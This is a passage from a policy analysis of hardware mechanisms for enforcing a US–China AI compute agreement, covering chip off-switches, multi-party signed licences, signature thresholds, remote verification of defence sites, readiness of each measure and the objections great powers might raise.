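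*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more flexible device, made of thousands of security blocks spread across each chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), each block controls some circuitry the chip needs and acts as a deadman's switch. The chip stops without a shutdown command when its authorisation runs out, and it can start again when authorisation resumes.

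Moving data centres abroad requires no new chip technology. If the owner left the agreement, the host country could cut the power, or confiscate or destroy the equipment. It would have to act quickly, since a large cluster could complete a forbidden training run within hours. It would also have to withstand pressure from the owner, and few countries could defy both the United States and China. A host that confiscated the chips could train a forbidden model itself, so the agreement should require it to disable them.

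Third-country siting suits commercial clusters better than military ones, because a defence ministry is very unlikely to break codes in a building that a foreign government can enter. It suits commercial clusters particularly well when they belong to mid-sized countries, which would find it hard to take their chips back by force.

### How a shared licence would work

A chip licence is a digitally signed message that permits a set amount of computation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version for export controls, in which chips run only for owners with regulatory approval. In a compute agreement, several governments would sign each licence:

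1. The manufacturer stores the parties' public keys in each chip. A public key lets the chip check a signature but not forge one.
2. The operator asks for a licence that names the chips and an amount of compute, such as 10^20 FLOP per chip.
3. Each party that approves signs the message with a secret key that only it holds.
4. The chip checks the signatures. If there are enough of them, it starts work and keeps count of how much it has done.
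5. When the allowance runs out, the chip looks for another licence in its memory. If it finds none, it halts or, in the version described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), may continue at reduced capacity.

If one party refuses to sign, nothing happens at first. The chips keep working until their allowances run out, and whether they then stop depends on how many signatures they need. The allowance therefore determines how much a government can still compute after a refusal. To keep that amount within the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, larger clusters need more frequent renewals:

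| H100s under one government | Largest allowance per chip | Time between renewals at 40 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^21 FLOP | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10^20 FLOP | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 10^19 FLOP | 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 10^18 FLOP | 42 minutes |

These allowances have to include any spare licences stored in the chip's memory. Spares protect an operator against a lost connection, but they also let a government compute for longer after a refusal.

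The meter counts all work alike, whether the chip is training a model or answering a doctor's question, so refusing to renew a licence stops both. It also does not record what the chips have been doing. A government could complete a forbidden run over many licence periods if the other parties kept renewing without checking, so licensing also needs some form of verification.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a narrower arrangement, in which several parties share control over whether risky training runs start. Other computing could continue during a dispute. But the parties need information about a run to judge it, and a defence ministry would want to tell them as little as possible.

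### Choosing who must sign

Aguirre (2025) suggests in *Keep the Future Human* that licences could require signatures from a minimum number of the governing parties. If *k* of *n* parties must sign, any *k* of them can keep a cluster running, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it. The table applies this to five parties, assuming that licences last 2.9 days and that each party independently misses one renewal in a hundred because of a technical fault.

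| Signatures required | Parties needed to stop a cluster | Parties needed to keep it running | Accidental stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | About six a year |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | One in eight years |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | One in 800 years |

If all five countries must sign a license, China alone could shut down every American chip in the system by refusing, and the United States could do the same to China. If three signatures are enough, a shutdown would take three countries refusing together. But the lower requirement weakens the safeguard, because the United States could license its own exempt run with the help of two allies.

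If the United States and China are the only licensors, a license must require either both signatures, which lets each country shut down the other, or only one, which lets each license itself. Adding neutral countries would help only if both powers believed those countries were neutral.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor, attached to each AI chip, that would enforce a set of rules, such as a ban on training above a certain amount of compute unless the model passes safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, had signed them. If the parties disagreed, the old rules would stay in force and the chips would keep working. If unanimity were required, no party could lift the limit for itself or shut down a rival's data centre by withholding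 a signature. A government that wanted an exempt training run would need the others to sign a rule change, which would make the exemption an authorised one.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could abuse its veto under this arrangement by secretly finding a flaw that frees its chips from the rules, then refusing to sign the repair. It would be the only party without a limit. The agreement could require fewer signatures for security repairs than for changes to the limit, though the parties would then argue about which updates are repairs. A party could also use its veto to stop the others from lowering the threshold as algorithms improve.

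The rules are also difficult to write. A processor can measure a computation but often cannot determine what the result will be used for, so Aarne and Petrie expect rules in the chip to work alongside verification. A compute limit is easier to express as a rule than a ban on malicious use, but the processors would still need to detect when many chips are working on the same run.

### Checking a defence site without reading its data

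Inspectors need to know how many chips a defence site has and whether those chips are training a model above the limit, but not which codes the site is breaking. Several methods try to let inspectors check this without revealing what else the site is doing.

Chips could report their own location. In the method Aguirre describes, a ground station sends a message to a chip and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. This could show that a ministry's chips are still in the region where it registered them, without revealing their address to an enemy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the main weakness as the secret key that each chip uses to sign, because the reply no longer proves where the chip is if someone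 has extracted the key.

The processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could also report on the workloads they run. Military data centres could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only brief, verifiable statements, for example that no run has exceeded 10^24 FLOP since a certain date. The off-switch design needs each site to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, equivalent to three or four pages of text, and the proposal acknowledges that operators of isolated sites may fear that even a message this short could leak information.

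Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the site logs everything its chips do, a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work to check the log, and the site then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 10^25 FLOP in a month, so it would have to account for at least 90 per cent of its computing to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP. Over a year, it would have to account for more than 99 per cent. The re-running also has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust with the secrets involved, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

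Restricting the connections between chips would reveal less. Training a large model requires groups of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering text queries requires very little. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. They would need access to the cables but not to the code. However, 128 H100s can reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over seven months, so enforcing that limit would require smaller groups or some other check at least twice a year. Better methods of training across slow connections would weaken this safeguard further.

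All of these methods could make a partial defence exclusion less dangerous, because a ministry could keep foreign inspectors away from its work and still give evidence that it obeys the limit. But they cannot stop a run, and Aarne and Petrie point out that a user can stop providing verification at any time. The other parties would then at least have a warning, which they would not get under a full exclusion.

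### What is ready

Tracking new chips is the most practical safeguard. Koopmanschap and Barten judge it feasible today to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Of the eight proposals they reviewed, six include production tracking, four kill switches and three licences built into a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. In his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI drafters, estimates that about three factories make all the relevant logic chips. He is much less sure that anyone could find small existing clusters.

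| Measure | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips through inspections | Possible immediately, with physical access | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible now | Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026 |
| Refusing service to customers of cloud providers | Deployable now | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026 |
| Licences in the firmware of existing chips | Design aims at deployment within a year | *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, 2024 |
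| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Probably needs minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| Security processors added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| Off-switches built into new chips | Years to design and make, and longer to replace older chips | *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025 |

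The short estimate for firmware licences is less encouraging than it looks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the H100 already has some of the necessary security features, but that firmware measures are not meant to provide perfect security. They may be good enough against smugglers. Scher calls governance through the chips themselves the "gold standard", but says that current chips are not secure enough against a state that owns them, which is the adversary an agreement between the United States and China would face.

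The two-year estimate for added processors dates from November 2024. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described hardware-based enforcement as largely theoretical. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to start with inspectors and cameras. The MIRI draft does this, giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips while the parties develop better methods.

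Finke hopes governments will build such infrastructure, but he assumes in his analysis that they have not. That assumption is realistic for the next few years.

### Would a great power accept outside control?

A government will be reluctant to let a rival disable its defence computers, since the rival might do so on the first day of a war. This is a decisive objection to putting every military chip under a shared licence. The objection is weaker against rules that block only very large training runs, because the army could keep using the models it already has. But it would still be unable to train a very large new model if it needed one during the war.

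Each bloc would have to trust hardware that a rival helped to design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest designing the security processor jointly, or fitting each chip with two security processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match. The second processor might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. But if a mismatch locks the device, each bloc has to trust the other not to cause one on purpose.

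Independent testing could make hidden flaws harder to introduce. Aarne and Petrie propose examining one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with a thousand devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With ten thousand, they would almost certainly pick one. The examination has to be thorough, because inspectors could pick a tampered device and still miss the flaw.

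Even a device that works as agreed can give its controllers too much power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that shared control could give every party with a veto "enormous power". For example, China could withhold licences until the United States relaxed its export controls. Aarne and Petrie see some value in this leverage, because countries behind in AI could use it to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. The leaders would probably consider this blackmail. The agreement could list the permitted grounds for refusal, but a chip without enough signatures stops working even if the refusal was unjustified.

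A shutdown system is also a target for attack, and a fault in it could block legitimate work across many data centres at once. Requiring several signatures prevents someone who steals a single key from licensing a run alone, but it does not protect against a party losing its key or going offline. A neutral body could hold reserve licences for such emergencies, as long as no government could use its reserve to exceed the training limit.

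A country with its own chip factories could build chips without any controls. Aarne and Petrie accept this, but argue that doing so would take time and give other parties a chance to react. No country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and the parties could keep it that way. This is a good argument if the limit is high enough that a violator would need a hundred thousand new chips, but under the MIRI draft a thousand would be enough.

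Those thousand chips could also come from existing stock. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of chips without security processors, followed by a recall to add the processors to some of them. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips, so a recall that missed one in a thousand would leave about 20,000, enough for twenty such clusters. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to keep looking for the missed chips long after the new chips were in use.
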